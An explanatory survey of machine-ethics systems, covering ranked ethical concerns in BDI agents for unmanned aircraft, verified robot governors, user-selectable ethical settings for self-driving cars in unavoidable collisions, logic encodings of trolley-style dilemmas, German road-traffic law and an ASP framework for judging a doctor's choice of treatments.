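With the ranks in the text, going straight on is the worst route because it alone violates a concern of rank 4. Turning right is worse than turning left because it violates a concern of rank 3. The aircraft turns left, probably breaking some lights and itself. (The notes for turning right omit the lights on that side, but adding them would only make that route worse.)

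The listing reverses the ranks. Under the plan order, an agent running it would continue into the manned aircraft, turn right towards the member of staff if that route were blocked, and turn left only as a last resort. The listing would be correct if 1 meant "gravest", but the same paper's listing for the intruder scenario gives a collision with an aircraft rank 4. Since Dennis and colleagues report that the agent turned left, the most likely explanation is an error in the printed code.

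Still, a human-readable encoding should make this sort of slip easy to see, and a reader cannot tell from `E(flightPhase(lineup), doNotCollidePeople, 2)` whether 2 is a high rank or a low one. The definition that Dennis and Fisher repeat from the 2016 journal version avoids this confusion by using an order relation without numbers. They write the policy as f4 > f3 > f2 > f1, where f1 is "do not harm people". Here ">" means that violating the item on the left is less unethical than violating the one on the right, so a reader who takes it to mean "matters more" will again get the policy backwards.

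### An intruder and a shortage of fuel

In another scenario, an unknown aircraft approaches head-on during cruise. The Rules of the Air require a right turn, which is the only response in the agent's own plans. The agent turns right, but the intruder keeps coming, so the agent asks for new plans. Turning left breaks the rule about turning right (rank 2). Returning to base risks hitting an aircraft (rank 4). An emergency landing risks hitting an aircraft (rank 4), hitting objects on the ground (rank 3) and breaking the 500-feet rule on low flying (rank 2). The agent turns left, but the intruder matches the turn, so the agent returns to base, which works.

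The low-fuel case is a better test of the plan order because the most serious concerns raised by two of the options have the same rank. If the agent cannot find a safe landing site, the planner offers a field with people in it, a field with overhead power lines and an empty public road. The agent rejects the field with people because hitting people has rank 5 here. The power lines and the road both risk damage to critical infrastructure, which has rank 4. But the field with power lines also risks a collision with objects on the ground, which has rank 3, so the agent lands on the road.

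This depends on how finely someone has divided the concerns. In the version Dennis and Fisher describe, choosing either the power lines or the road violates only "do not damage property", so the policy ranks them equally.

### What the model checker proved

Gwendolen comes with a model checker called AJPF, which researchers later also used for the smart-home reasoner Juno. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026), which still recommends Gwendolen, points out that AJPF checks the code the agent will run. Many checkers work on a separate model of the program, which may differ from the program itself.

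Dennis and colleagues applied AJPF to the intruder scenario. They fixed the three emergency plans and the concerns each violates, and let the intruder appear or disappear at any moment. The checker explored every combination of plans succeeding and failing, and so every order in which the agent might try them. For each of the four concerns, it proved that whenever the chosen plan violates that concern, every plan the agent has not yet tried violates the same concern or one listed after it as at least as grave. Each proof took 21 to 25 seconds and covered 54 states.

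These properties are weaker than a guarantee that the agent always picks the most ethical plan. If the left turn failed, a faulty agent could make an emergency landing instead of returning to base, and all four properties would still hold. The landing violates three concerns and returning to base violates only the gravest of them, so returning to base ranks higher in the plan order. But the properties depend only on the gravest concern each plan violates, which is the same for both. Dennis and colleagues mention that further properties of the same kind could establish that the agent always takes the best option.

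However, the four properties would expose a reversed policy, because they name the concerns in order of gravity and do not use the ranks in the program. If someone checked properties of this form for the brake failure with the listing as printed, the proof would fail, since the agent would choose to hit the manned aircraft when a plan that hits only lights was available. The 2013 paper reports proofs only for the intruder case.

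Dennis lists two other ways in which the aircraft work varied the situation. One tests the plan order in general by leaving the plans anonymous and trying every combination of violated concerns. The other tests the policy itself by fixing the plans and what they violate, and varying which plans are available. Dennis and Fisher describe a check of the second kind for an emergency landing with four possible sites, the three above and an empty field. Each site may or may not be available, which makes sixteen combinations, and the checker confirmed that the aircraft lands on a public road only when the empty field is unavailable.

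These checks do not test whether the planner has listed the right concerns for each plan. *Formal Raising* (2026) accurately summarises the result as showing that an agent selects the most ethical plan available "according to a specified policy".

### One person or five

Dennis and colleagues state that the agent considers only whether a plan violates a concern, not to what degree. A route that hits one person and a route that hits five both violate "do not collide with people", so the plan order ranks them equally. It also ranks a slight risk of hitting someone the same as a near certainty, because the notes list whatever a route puts at risk.

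In the brake-failure case, the ranks partly make up for this. A collision with a manned aircraft outranks a collision with people on the ground, presumably because an aircraft may have several people on board who could all die in the crash. The designers have built an estimate of the number of deaths into the rank. That estimate would be wrong if the aircraft ahead had only a pilot on board and there were ten staff to the right.

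In the collision example, a policy with the single concern "do not harm people" has this result:

| Option | One concern for everyone | One concern per person |
|---|---|---|
| Straight on | people | A, B |
| Left | people | C |
| Right | people | D |

If a single concern covers everyone, all three options violate the same set of concerns, so the agent may kill both A and B as readily as C or D alone. Leaving the final P out of the weak constraint in ASP causes the same error, because two deaths become one entry in a set.

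Adding a minor concern that looks sensible makes the problem worse. Suppose the policy also includes "do not damage the car" at a lower rank, and only hitting the barrier damages the car. The right turn now violates two concerns, while each of the other options violates one. The agent will therefore rule out the right turn, which kills D, because it also dents the car, and will remain indifferent between killing C and killing both A and B.

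If each person has a separate concern, all at the same rank, the policy again takes the number of people into account. Going straight on violates two of these concerns and turning either way violates one, so the agent turns left or right, and the tie between C and D remains. In this case, the policy gives the same result as the ASP program.

However, Dennis and colleagues did not design their definition for plans that raise several concerns of equal rank. When two plans differ only at a lower rank, it requires each graver concern in the better plan to match "exactly one" concern in the worse plan. Suppose two plans each kill two people and one of them also wrecks the car. Each death in the better plan then matches two deaths in the other, not exactly one, so on a literal reading the plans tie. If one plan kills two people and the other kills one and wrecks the car, a literal reading makes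 each plan more ethical than the other. Pairing the concerns one to one, or using the counts n(p, k) as above, removes both problems.

A policy written before the journey also can't name the people the car will meet. A designer could instead write concerns such as "do not kill anyone", "do not kill two or more people" and "do not kill three or more people", all at the same rank. Going straight on would violate two of these, and each turn would violate one. The number of violations would match the number of deaths, up to the largest number the designer included.

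Separate concerns also make it possible to rank people. If D's concern is one rank above the others, the agent prefers to kill C. If there is no pavement to steer onto, it prefers killing both A and B to killing D, and it would also prefer killing twenty pedestrians to killing D. The plan order cannot give passengers just a small extra weight, which would avoid that result.

The counting problem is not inherent in BDI agents. *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (Dennis, Fisher and Winfield, 2015) describes a robot that simulates each possible action and scores what happens to everyone nearby. In the scoring it discusses, staying safe scores 0, a collision scores 4 and falling into a hole scores 10. The robot adds up the scores for all the humans and keeps the actions with the lowest total. It considers the scores for robots only after that. One reason Dennis and colleagues give for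 adding the scores is to minimise the number of people harmed.

In the collision example, with a death scored as 10, this method gives the same totals as the weighted preference. It uses a ranking between humans and robots, and weights among humans, so three collisions, which total 12, are worse than one fall.

### Governors with several reasoners

In *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning*, Dennis and Fisher (2018) looked back at Ethan and similar systems and asked what an ethical concern should be. Ethan treats colliding with people and colliding with aircraft as separate concerns, though both are about safety. Dennis and Fisher also thought it unclear how far concerns need a degree of severity or uncertainty.

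In their proposal, several evidential reasoners each assess the available options for one kind of concern, such as safety or privacy, by whatever method suits it. Simulation, for example, can predict a collision but is not much use for predicting an intrusion on someone's autonomy. The reasoners pass their findings in logical or numerical form to an ethical arbiter, which compares the options and returns its decision. The evidence may include how severe a harm is, how certain it is and how many people it affects, all of which Ethan lacks. Researchers could then verify the arbiter without also having to check the reasoners' accuracy.

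*Implementing Ethical Governors in BDI* (2022) turns this design into reusable agents in Jason, another BDI language, and adds an execution agent to the reasoners and the arbiter. Its two case studies, one using utilitarian reasoning and the other using deontic logic (the logic of obligation and permission), show that the same governor can use either kind of theory.

Another successor, described in *A Defeasible Logic Implementation of Ethical Reasoning* (Dennis and Perea del Olmo, 2021), changes the form of the rules so that each holds unless a stronger one defeats it. In one example about Covid-19, unvaccinated people ought not to go to work, but a stronger rule cancels this for key workers. The designer writes each exception as a separate rule and can add more without editing the original. Ethan, by contrast, ranks every concern in a context in one overall order.

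The logic is less suited to choosing between plans. In a medical example, it yielded a doctor's obligations to examine a patient and to obtain her consent, but not the requirement that consent come first. It also ranks rules but doesn't compute totals, so another part of the system would have to count deaths for it to apply a preference for fewer.

### A robot ordered by Asimov's laws

In *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots* (2019), Bremner, Dennis and colleagues put a governor of this type on a real robot. They tested it with Isaac Asimov's fictional laws, under which a robot must protect humans, then obey them, then protect itself. These laws are well known and already ranked, though the researchers did not regard them as a good ethical code.

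The governor sits between the part of the robot that proposes tasks and the part that carries them out. It simulates each proposed task and measures how close the human and the robot would come to danger. If every proposal leaves the human too close, it generates three new tasks, each sending the robot to a point on the human's path. Ethan requests new plans only when its ordinary ones have run out, whereas this robot can interrupt a task that is going well because a human is in danger.

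It then compares the tasks law by law, using a threshold. In most of the experiments, any two tasks that kept the human more than 1.5 metres from danger counted as equal under the first law, and the robot went on to the next law. If both tasks brought the human closer than that, the one with the larger distance ranked higher. Bremner and colleagues introduced thresholds so that small changes in sensor readings would not change the robot's behaviour. The thresholds also create ties. Without ties, the lower laws, like duty in the hospital example, would have almost no influence.

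The printed formula for this comparison mistakenly puts the task with the shorter distance first, whereas the preferred task in the prose description is the one that keeps the human further from danger. The robot itself behaved correctly.

A second robot played the human in five experiments, in an arena of 3 by 2.5 metres with one dangerous object and one safe one:

- With the dangerous object as its own goal, the robot went to the safe object instead.
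- When the human ordered it to the dangerous object, it went.
- When the human walked towards danger, the robot moved to intercept. Two of the three interception points kept the human safe, and it chose the one that was safer for itself.
- With an order to go to the dangerous object while the human was walking there, it stopped the human first and obeyed afterwards.
- With an extra rule that favoured arriving early, it chose a later interception point, where it would have longer to wait.

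Bremner and colleagues report one representative trial of each. The experiments involve only one human, so they don't test a choice between people, which Asimov's laws don't address either. In the collision example, every option breaks the first law. If the governor recorded only that the law was broken, the choice would depend on the law about self-protection, and the car would avoid the barrier to protect itself.

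The proofs took much more computation than Ethan's. Bremner and colleagues had the checker try every possible result of comparing the tasks, and verified one property for each law. For example, if the robot picks a task that takes it further from the place it was ordered to, the alternative must put the human in more danger. With two tasks, each proof took under a minute and covered 1,192 states. With three tasks, they stopped the checker after a week. They then assumed that if one task is better than a second, and the second is better than a third, the first is better than the third. This cut the search to about 1.7 million states, and each proof took between 64 and 77 hours.

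Those proofs concern a translation of the robot's Python rules into a form AJPF can read, so they depend on the translation being accurate. The proofs about Ethan do not rely on such a translation, but Ethan flew only in simulated scenarios, using plans its designers had written.

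## Self-driving cars in unavoidable collisions

Ethan's designers fixed the ranking of concerns in advance, and nobody on board an aircraft could change it. In a car, the person at risk may also be the customer, and *Ethical decision system for autonomous vehicles in unavoidable accident scenarios* (Millan Blanquel, 2021) proposed letting the user choose the ranking. The thesis takes the idea of ranked concerns from Dennis and colleagues and lets the user pick from five rankings on the dashboard screen, each named after an ethical theory.

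When the car detects a likely collision, it brakes, and if there is too little time to brake, it looks for a safe way to steer. It uses this setting only if every manoeuvre would end in a crash. It can then turn left, turn right or keep its direction. A BDI agent written in Jason makes the choice, while MATLAB simulates the car, the road and the sensors.

### Five settings and eight concerns

Four of the eight concerns do most of the work:

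- **Number:** harm as few people as possible.
- **Damage:** do as little damage as possible to any one person.
- **Passengers:** do not harm the people in the car.
- **Outsiders:** do not harm pedestrians or bystanders.

Number and damage can conflict. Hurting two people who survive is worse for number than killing one person, but better for damage.

| Setting | Highest | Next | Next | Lowest of the four |
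|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | number | damage | passengers and outsiders, equal | |
| Distributive justice | damage | number | passengers and outsiders, equal | |
| Kantian | outsiders | number | passengers | damage |
| Altruist | outsiders | passengers | number | damage |
| Egoist | passengers | outsiders | number | damage |

The other four concerns rank below these, in the same order under every setting: other vehicles with people in them, children or incapacitated people inside the car, animals, and inanimate objects. Children in the car already count as passengers, so the separate concern for them can only break ties.

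The distributive justice setting comes from the philosopher John Rawls, who asked what people would agree to if they did not know which position they would occupy. On the thesis's reading, they would try to make the worst outcome as good as possible, so this setting puts damage first. The Kantian setting puts outsiders first so that the car does not use them as a means to its passengers' ends.

The egoist setting applies only when there are at least as many passengers as people outside the car, because Millan Blanquel assumes that no legal system would let a car sacrifice two or more lives to save one.

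The agent follows a separate procedure for each setting rather than working through these rankings directly. Most of the procedures use a severity score, the sum of two numbers. The first depends on the type of crash and comes from US statistics on fatal accidents. The second depends on what the car would hit. It is 0.4 for pedestrians, 0.3 for vehicles, 0.2 for animals and 0.1 for objects. The rankings have therefore partly become weights. The crash figures seem to reflect how many people die in each type of crash overall, not how likely one such crash is to kill, so a common type could score high without being especially dangerous.

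### One accident under five settings

In one of the simulated accidents, the car is travelling at 14 metres per second (about 50 km/h) with two passengers. A pedestrian steps out in front of it. An oncoming lorry blocks the left, and a second pedestrian and a parked vehicle are on the right. (The thesis lists one passenger in its table of starting conditions, but its text and the agent's printouts have two.)

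The utilitarian agent gives the passengers priority because they outnumber the pedestrian in its path. Turning left would harm both passengers, so the agent stays on course and hits the pedestrian.

Under distributive justice, the agent counts two people involved if it turns left and three if it turns right or goes straight on, so it turns left into the lorry.

**Kantian.** Left is the only direction in which the car misses both pedestrians, so it turns left.

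**Altruist.** The agent gives the same reason and also turns left, although this is the most dangerous option for the passengers.

**Egoist.** The legal limit does not apply because the agent counts more passengers than affected pedestrians. Going left has the worse severity score and going right still involves a pedestrian, so the car goes straight.

The utilitarian and distributive justice settings give different results here partly because they count people differently. If the car goes straight on, the utilitarian setting counts one person harmed, while distributive justice counts three people involved because it includes both passengers, even though hitting a pedestrian would probably not hurt them. A user who compared the two settings would attribute the different results to a difference in values.

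In this run the distributive justice agent also adds the number of people to the severity score, instead of multiplying them as the written procedure specifies. This gives 2.372 for left and 3.35 for right. Severity scores are always well below 1, so one extra person outweighs any difference in severity. In practice, the setting therefore prioritises the number of people over damage, despite ranking damage first.

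The severity figures are also inconsistent. The thesis lists 0.010 for a head-on crash and 0.072 for a rear-end crash, but the score for turning left into the lorry uses 0.072. With the listed head-on figure, left would score 0.310 and right 0.35, and the egoist agent would lose its reason for rejecting the left turn.

Millan Blanquel ran all five settings on four accidents:

| Accident | Utilitarian and egoist | Distributive justice, Kantian and altruist |
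|---|---|---|
| Free lane on the left | left, hits nobody | left, hits nobody |
| The accident above | straight on, hits a pedestrian | left, hits the oncoming vehicle |
| One passenger, two pedestrians | right, hits a parked vehicle | right, hits a parked vehicle |
| Two passengers, one pedestrian | straight on, hits the pedestrian | right, hits a parked vehicle |

Across the twenty runs, the five settings produced only two patterns of behaviour. Millan Blanquel attributes this to the small number of available manoeuvres, and argues that the record of the agent's reasoning still matters because people want to know why a car acted as it did. That is reasonable, but a user's choice between the Kantian and altruist settings would not have changed what happened to anyone in these tests.

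The last row is the most worrying because the utilitarian car kills one person to spare two people what may be a minor crash. The thesis assumes that any pedestrian the car hits will die, but it gives a crash with a parked vehicle a danger figure of 0.012, one of its lowest. Act utilitarianism would not recommend this choice, which the car makes because its setting puts the number of people harmed ahead of how badly they are harmed.

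The thesis also assumes perfect information about the scene, and nobody had tried the system in a physical car.

### The settings in the collision example

Both the rankings and the procedures can be applied to the collision example. For the rankings, suppose the car compares its options on one concern at a time, starting with the highest-ranked, much as Ethan compares plans.

| Setting | Result from the ranking | Result from the procedure |
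|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | left, C dies | right, D dies |
| Distributive justice | left, C dies | right, D dies |
| Kantian | right, D dies | right, D dies |
| Altruist | right, D dies | right, D dies |
| Egoist, before the legal limit | left, C dies | |
| Egoist, with the legal limit | right, D dies | right, D dies |

Under the utilitarian and distributive justice rankings, left and right tie on every concern about people, so the lowest concern, not hitting inanimate objects, determines the choice. The car kills C, the bystander, because the alternative would involve hitting a barrier. A policy for Ethan had the same fault when it included damage to the car.

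The utilitarian procedure gives the opposite answer. A, B and C outnumber the one passenger, so the procedure compares the severity scores for left and right. Hitting a pedestrian scores 0.17 + 0.4 = 0.57 and hitting a fixed object scores 0.10 + 0.1 = 0.20, so the car turns right and kills D. The distributive justice procedure also turns right, because that option involves only D.

The legal limit on egoism is broader than its purpose requires. It is meant to stop the car from killing several people to save one, but it also applies here, where turning left would kill one person to save one. This is because the procedure compares the number of passengers with the number of people outside the car, not with the number each option would kill. The presence of A and B therefore switches the egoist setting off and D dies, as D would have under any other setting.

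The names of the settings do not reliably indicate what they do. *What Moral Decisions Should Driverless Cars Make* (Rahwan, 2020), a talk about public attitudes, presents Kant's position as a duty not to take any action that explicitly harms someone, even if letting the car continue harms more people. A car following that rule would go straight on and kill A and B, whereas Millan Blanquel's Kantian car turns right and kills D.

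### The Moral Machine

Rahwan's group also built the best-known survey on these dilemmas, the Moral Machine, an online game in which a self-driving car has to kill one of two groups. Players see thirteen cases in a session. The groups differ in size, species, sex, age, fitness and social status, and in whether the pedestrians are crossing legally. In one case, which artint.info's *Social Impact* reproduces, the brakes fail. Going straight kills a man and a baby crossing on red, and swerving kills a pregnant woman crossing legally.

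In TORCH's *New St Cross Special Ethics Seminar*, Edmond Awad reported on 40 million decisions by 3 million people in 200 countries and territories (other accounts give 233). Most players would swerve, killing one person instead of five. According to a talk abstract in the University of Liverpool's *Robotics and Autonomous Systems Series*, most would also spare the young over the old, women over men, higher-status people over lower-status people, and the fit over the overweight. The strength of these preferences varied, and Awad found clusters of countries that differed substantially.

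These players chose to play an online game, so they are not a representative sample of the public. The game also gives them details about strangers, such as their jobs, that a car would rarely have.

### Axioms for who dies and what matters

TPTP's *The Deathly Dilemma* is a logic exercise based on cases of this kind. TPTP is a library of test problems for automated theorem provers, programs that search for a proof of a statement from a set of axioms. Participants decide what the car should do and write down their reason. They then encode the case and their morality as axioms, and use the prover Vampire to try to prove a conjecture about the right action. Participants are instructed to "be surprised", adjust their morality and try again.

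Three groups of axioms make up the encoding. Scenario axioms describe the case, background axioms calculate who dies, and morality axioms specify what matters. TPTP's *Background Axioms* has two decisions, `straight` and `swerve`, and sorts the dead into pedestrians who obeyed the law, pedestrians who broke it, and passengers. It then adds them up:

```
total_human_deaths(D) =
  $sum(passenger_human_deaths(D),
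       pedestrian_human_deaths(D))
```

For the man, the baby and the pregnant woman, this gives 2 for `straight` and 1 for `swerve`. A simple morality axiom could use these totals:

```
! [D1:decision, D2:decision] :
  ( $less(total_human_deaths(D1), total_human_deaths(D2))
    => take_decision(D1) )
```

The `!` means "for all", and `=>` means "implies". If one decision kills fewer people than another, the car takes it. Vampire can then prove `take_decision(swerve)`. Someone who thinks only law-abiding pedestrians should count could replace `total_human_deaths` with `law_abiding_human_deaths`. The totals become 0 for going straight and 1 for swerving, so Vampire now proves that the car should go straight, which kills two people.

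The axiom works for two options but fails on the collision example, which has three. Going left and going right each kill fewer people than going straight, so the axiom implies that the car does both. This contradicts a background axiom that the car makes at most one decision. In classical logic, every statement follows from a contradiction. Vampire proves a conjecture by assuming that it is false and deriving a contradiction, so it could also prove that the car should go straight and kill A and B.

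Writing the preference as a prohibition avoids this. The axiom then only prohibits the car from taking a decision when another would kill fewer people, which rules out going straight and leaves left and right open. But with this axiom, Vampire cannot prove that the car does anything. The TPTP file contains an axiom that would force a choice between going straight and swerving, but it is commented out. With a version of that axiom for three options, Vampire could prove "left or right" but neither one alone. The ASP program reached the same tie.

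A more serious fault is in the background axioms. The function `man` takes the numbers of ordinary men, large men, elderly men, doctors, executives, athletes and boys, and returns their sum. It therefore returns 1 for a single ordinary man and also for a single boy. Because the logic treats equal numbers as interchangeable, the prover can infer from a scenario in which an ordinary man dies that a boy dies in it too.

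This does not matter for a total, but it does for the axiom that counts dead children, because that axiom is meant to recover the number of boys from the sum. With a stray dollar sign corrected, the axiom implies that the same crash kills both no children and one child. Any scenario in the intended form then makes the axioms contradictory, even if the user's morality never mentions children. Whether Vampire finds the contradiction depends on how its search goes. If it does, it can prove both that the car should swerve and that it should go straight.

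A simpler mistake is that the count of "women and children" adds the number of women to the number of children. Girls are in both groups, so a girl counts twice and a boy once.

None of these mistakes is visible in the English comments beside the axioms. TPTP's *The Lessons* concludes that people's morals are hard to know, formalise, encode and predict. The exercise also has an alternative "math model" that doesn't use proof. Participants rate how important features such as age or lawfulness are and whom they want to save within each. A formula then adds up a score for each group, and the model predicts that participants will save the group with the higher score. This weighted preference gives an answer unless the scores tie.

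### What German law excludes

An ethics commission appointed by the German government published twenty rules for automated driving in 2017. Under these rules, protecting people takes priority over protecting animals and property if an accident is unavoidable. The rules prohibit any distinction based on personal features such as age, sex, or physical or mental constitution. They also prohibit offsetting victims against one another, although general programming to reduce the number of people injured may be justifiable. People who help create the risks of traffic must not sacrifice people who do not.

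Germany put part of this into law in 2021 by adding section 1e to its Road Traffic Act (Bundesministerium der Justiz, *Straßenverkehrsgesetz*, 1909). The law requires an autonomous vehicle to have an accident-avoidance system designed to avoid and reduce harm. If harm to one legally protected interest or another is unavoidable, the system must consider the importance of each interest and give human life the highest priority. If every alternative endangers human life, the system must not further weigh the lives by personal characteristics.

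Applied to the encodings above, the provision seems to have these results:

| What the axiom or concern counts | Status under the 2021 provision |
|---|---|
| All human deaths equally | probably allowed |
| All deaths, with animals equal to humans | excluded, since human life has priority |
| Men, women, children, doctors or homeless people separately | excluded |
| Children or incapacitated passengers separately | excluded |
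| Law-abiding and law-breaking pedestrians separately | unclear |
| Passengers and outsiders separately | unclear |

The second row covers TPTP's function `total_deaths`, which adds people and animals. A participant who used it in place of `total_human_deaths` would rank the deaths of three cats as worse than the deaths of two people. The fourth row covers one of Millan Blanquel's own concerns, although the thesis states that its system does not differentiate between people. Crossing on red is conduct and being a passenger is a role, so neither is obviously a personal characteristic. But the commission's rule about uninvolved people would count against an egoist setting that steers the car at a bystander.

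The wording of the statute probably allows a bare count of deaths, since it uses no personal characteristics and serves the aim of reducing harm. The commission's rules are harder to reconcile, since they forbid offsetting victims but may permit a general policy of reducing their number. The commission explains that a policy adopted in advance can lower the risk for every road user equally, before anyone knows who the victims will be, and that this differs from sacrificing an identified person. This distinction is difficult for a programmer to apply because the same line of code that sets the general policy also selects C or D when the car crashes.

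The constitutional objection is that human dignity forbids treating a person as a mere means or an interchangeable quantity. Von Ungern-Sternberg (2019), in *Tod durch Algorithmus*, notes that permitting algorithms to make life-and-death decisions could therefore look like accepting that human lives have unequal worth. The objection is stronger against the axioms that count children or doctors separately than against counting everyone alike, but even an equal count treats people as quantities.

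Kirchmair (2023) takes the opposite side in *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars*, arguing that the duty of European states to protect life gives minimising harm a prominent role, potentially even where this means offsetting lives. He says Germany leads the world in regulating self-driving cars, but thinks the Act is too reluctant about dilemmas to be a model for other countries.

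In the collision example, these rules weigh against steering left, because C is on the pavement and has no part in the traffic risk. Millan Blanquel, reviewing the legal literature, similarly concludes that deliberately swerving into an unsuspecting passer-by would not be acceptable, while sacrificing a passenger might be if the passenger had knowingly agreed to it in a contract. That leaves going straight or turning right. A count of deaths favours turning right, but the 2021 provision does not itself settle the matter.

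A rule that counts deaths without regard to personal characteristics can still be unfair if it considers each person's chance of survival. *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles* (Goodall, 2014) points out that a car that minimises total harm would hit the vehicle with the better safety rating, and would hit a motorcyclist with a helmet rather than one without. Similarly, if older people are more likely to die from the same impact, a car that minimises expected deaths will tend to hit younger people, even if no axiom mentions age.

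### Who should choose the order

Millan Blanquel argues for letting users choose the car's ethical setting because people and cultures disagree about ethics and will go on disagreeing, as they do about abortion. A body of experts might agree on a setting that much of the public rejects. Letting users choose within legal limits would respect these differences and might make people more willing to accept the cars.

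One worry about letting users choose their car's ethical setting is that most would choose to protect themselves. Rahwan reports that most respondents wanted cars to minimise total harm but would not buy such a car. Millan Blanquel, summarising the surveys by Rahwan and two colleagues, adds that only 23% approved of sacrificing the passenger to save a single pedestrian, though approval rose with the number of pedestrians. Some researchers therefore defend one mandatory setting, because everyone would be at greater risk from other people's cars if all users chose to protect themselves.

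The case for letting users choose is much stronger for the altruist setting than for the egoist setting, because altruists accept a risk to their own lives, while egoists shift it to pedestrians who had no say. The altruist's other passengers may not have agreed to the risk either. Leaving the decision to the manufacturer would not obviously help, since it has to sell to the same buyers.

An "ethical knob", which Millan Blanquel also discusses, would let users set how much weight the car gives to their own lives relative to others'. Users could then give passengers slightly more weight, which Ethan's ranking could not express. The knob's proposers want the law to cap this weight, because a high enough value would make the car put pedestrians in serious danger to spare its passenger a slight risk.

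The weights could also come from public surveys. Gros, Kester and colleagues (2025), in *Modelling societal preferences for automated vehicle behaviour with ethical goal functions*, tried this with 89 Dutch university students. Each student chose, in 24 cases, between two actions by the car and a status quo option. The options varied in six attributes: physical harm, psychological harm, moral responsibility for the danger, legality, environmental harm, and "fair innings" (whether the victim has had the chance to live a full life).

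The researchers fitted a multinomial logit model to the choices. In its simplest form, each option gets a utility

U = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₆x₆,

where each x is the level of an attribute and each w is its weight. The probability of choosing an option is e^U divided by the sum of e^U over all the options. Fitting the model means finding the weights that make the students' actual choices most probable. A car could then use the same weights to score its own options, and the researchers propose updating them regularly with new input from the public and other stakeholders.

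To test the model, Gros and colleagues repeatedly fitted it to four-fifths of the data and predicted the rest. It predicted 63.8% of choices correctly on average, with a standard deviation of 3.3 percentage points. Random guessing would get about 33% right with three options and about 50% with two. The weights therefore capture something about the students' preferences, but the model predicts more than a third of the choices wrongly. The researchers warn against generalising from Dutch students to other cultures.

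The design also limits what can be learned from the weights about minimising deaths. Physical harm has four levels, from no harm to fatality, and none of them records the number of deaths. In the collision example, all three options would be at the top level, so the choice between killing two people and killing one would depend on the other attributes. No student weighed a death against a minor injury, because Gros and colleagues kept severe and minor harms in separate cases. They expected physical harm to outweigh everything else if the two were mixed. "Fair innings" is largely a matter of age, so a German car could probably not use it to choose between victims.

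The speaker in the Liverpool abstract makes the more basic objection that survey results are largely irrelevant to what a car should do. On this view, designers should start from duties of justice that a state could legitimately enforce. This seems right for preferences such as sparing fit people over overweight people, since their popularity is no reason to build them in. It is less convincing when several policies are compatible with everyone's rights and a society has to choose one. A representative survey would then be useful evidence, but a legislature would still have to decide, because it answers to pedestrians as well as car buyers.

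### Whether such collisions are too rare to matter

Many researchers think the debate concentrates on the wrong cases. Dario Cecchini, quoted in Autonomous Vehicle International, calls the choice between hitting a lethal obstacle and hitting a pedestrian unrealistic. Suryana, Calvert and colleagues argue in *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (2025) that the attention to rare crashes has left routine decisions underexplored. They interviewed 18 experts on automated vehicles about what a car should consider when it plans a manoeuvre, and sorted the answers into 13 categories of reasons. When discussing how to overtake a cyclist, the experts consistently put safety first and were flexible about compliance with traffic rules.

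Goodall replies that ethical decisions arise wherever there is risk, and driving always involves some. Engineers already have to decide how a car should respond to a cat, a deer or a child in the road. Americans drive 4.8 trillion kilometres a year, so even unusual situations should occur regularly. He adds that the trolley problem is simpler than real driving because it involves one decision with known consequences.

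This reply mostly supports the critics' priorities, because it shows that everyday driving needs ethics but not that designers should spend their time on axioms for collisions in which someone is certain to die. Every time a car passes a cyclist, the distance it keeps divides risk between the cyclist, the passengers and oncoming traffic. A ranking that puts passengers first would affect far more people through routine decisions like this than through unavoidable collisions.

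Although unavoidable collisions are rare, cars still need some rule for handling them. Without one, a car may brake and keep its direction, which in the collision example kills two people instead of one.

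## A doctor's choice judged by eight ethical principles

Each of the car's five settings combined a view about which harms matter with a procedure for choosing, so nobody could change one without changing the other. In 2017, Berreby and colleagues published a framework that separates the two. They wrote eight ethical principles as short ASP rules and applied them to the same decision, a doctor's choice between three experimental treatments. When they changed only the definition of what is good, the choice under act utilitarianism changed from the treatment that kills the most patients to the one that kills the fewest.

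### Four models

The framework begins with an action model, which describes what happens. It uses the event calculus, a logical language in which events change facts. A fact that can change, such as whether a patient is alive, is called a fluent. Every event has preconditions, the fluents that must hold for it to occur, and effects, the fluents it makes true or false. An action also needs an agent to perform it, whereas an automatic event occurs as soon as its preconditions hold. Giving a patient a drug is an action, and the patient's death from it is an automatic event. The program simulates each option separately from the same starting point and records what occurs at each moment.

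A causal model then identifies which events led to which. An event causes a fluent if the event occurs, the fluent is one of its effects, and the fluent then holds. A fluent causes an event if the fluent is one of the event's preconditions and the event occurs. Chaining these causal links gives all the consequences of an action, including indirect ones.

The framework applies ethical theories only after this. A theory of the Good defines which outcomes are valuable, and the model of the Good uses one to mark events as good or bad and weight them. A theory of the Right defines which actions are permissible, and the model of the Right applies one or more of these theories to the consequences of each action. For each principle, it returns the set of permitted actions, which can be empty. The framework does not choose between the principles.

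Berreby and colleagues had criticised ACORDA's label for intentional killing, and keeping the facts free of ethics is meant to avoid such labels. This separation also saves time. Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia's 2018 paper *Cadre déclaratif modulaire d’évaluation d’actions selon différents principes éthiques* reports that running the models one after another took 1.8 seconds for the doctor's choice, while one combined program took 14 seconds.

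### Three treatments and the rules for choosing

The disease is harrowing to live with, and the treatments have these effects on a group of 100 patients:

| Treatment | Cured | Killed | Unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha | 15 | 20 | 65 |
| Beta | 30 | 25 | 45 |
| Gamma | 50 | 30 | 20 |

Thirty of the patients whom Gamma cures each need an organ from one of the thirty it kills. To represent this, the program adds an effect to the event in which thirty patients die, and that effect triggers thirty more cures. The program has no randomness, so a death rate of 20% means exactly twenty deaths.

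In the first version of the case, the doctor's theory of the Good is helpfulness. Curing people is helpful, killing them is the opposite, and leaving them unchanged is neither. The score of each good or bad effect is the number of people affected, times a weight for those people, times a weight for the value at stake. Both weights are 1 here, so curing 15 people scores 15 and killing 20 scores −20. An action's score is the sum of its consequences' scores.

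Berreby and colleagues write each principle as a list of reasons for forbidding an action, and by negation as failure the program permits any action that it has no reason to forbid. For act utilitarianism, with `imp` for "impermissible", the rule is:

```
imp(actUti,A1) :- weightAct(A1,N1), weightAct(A2,N2), N1<N2.
```

An action A1 with score N1 is impermissible if some action A2 has a higher score.

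The principle of least bad consequence looks only at the worst thing each action leads to. Without its labels for simulations and times, the rule is:

```
imp(leastBad,A1) :- worstCons(A1,E1), worstCons(A2,E2),
                    worse(E1,E2), A1!=A2.
```

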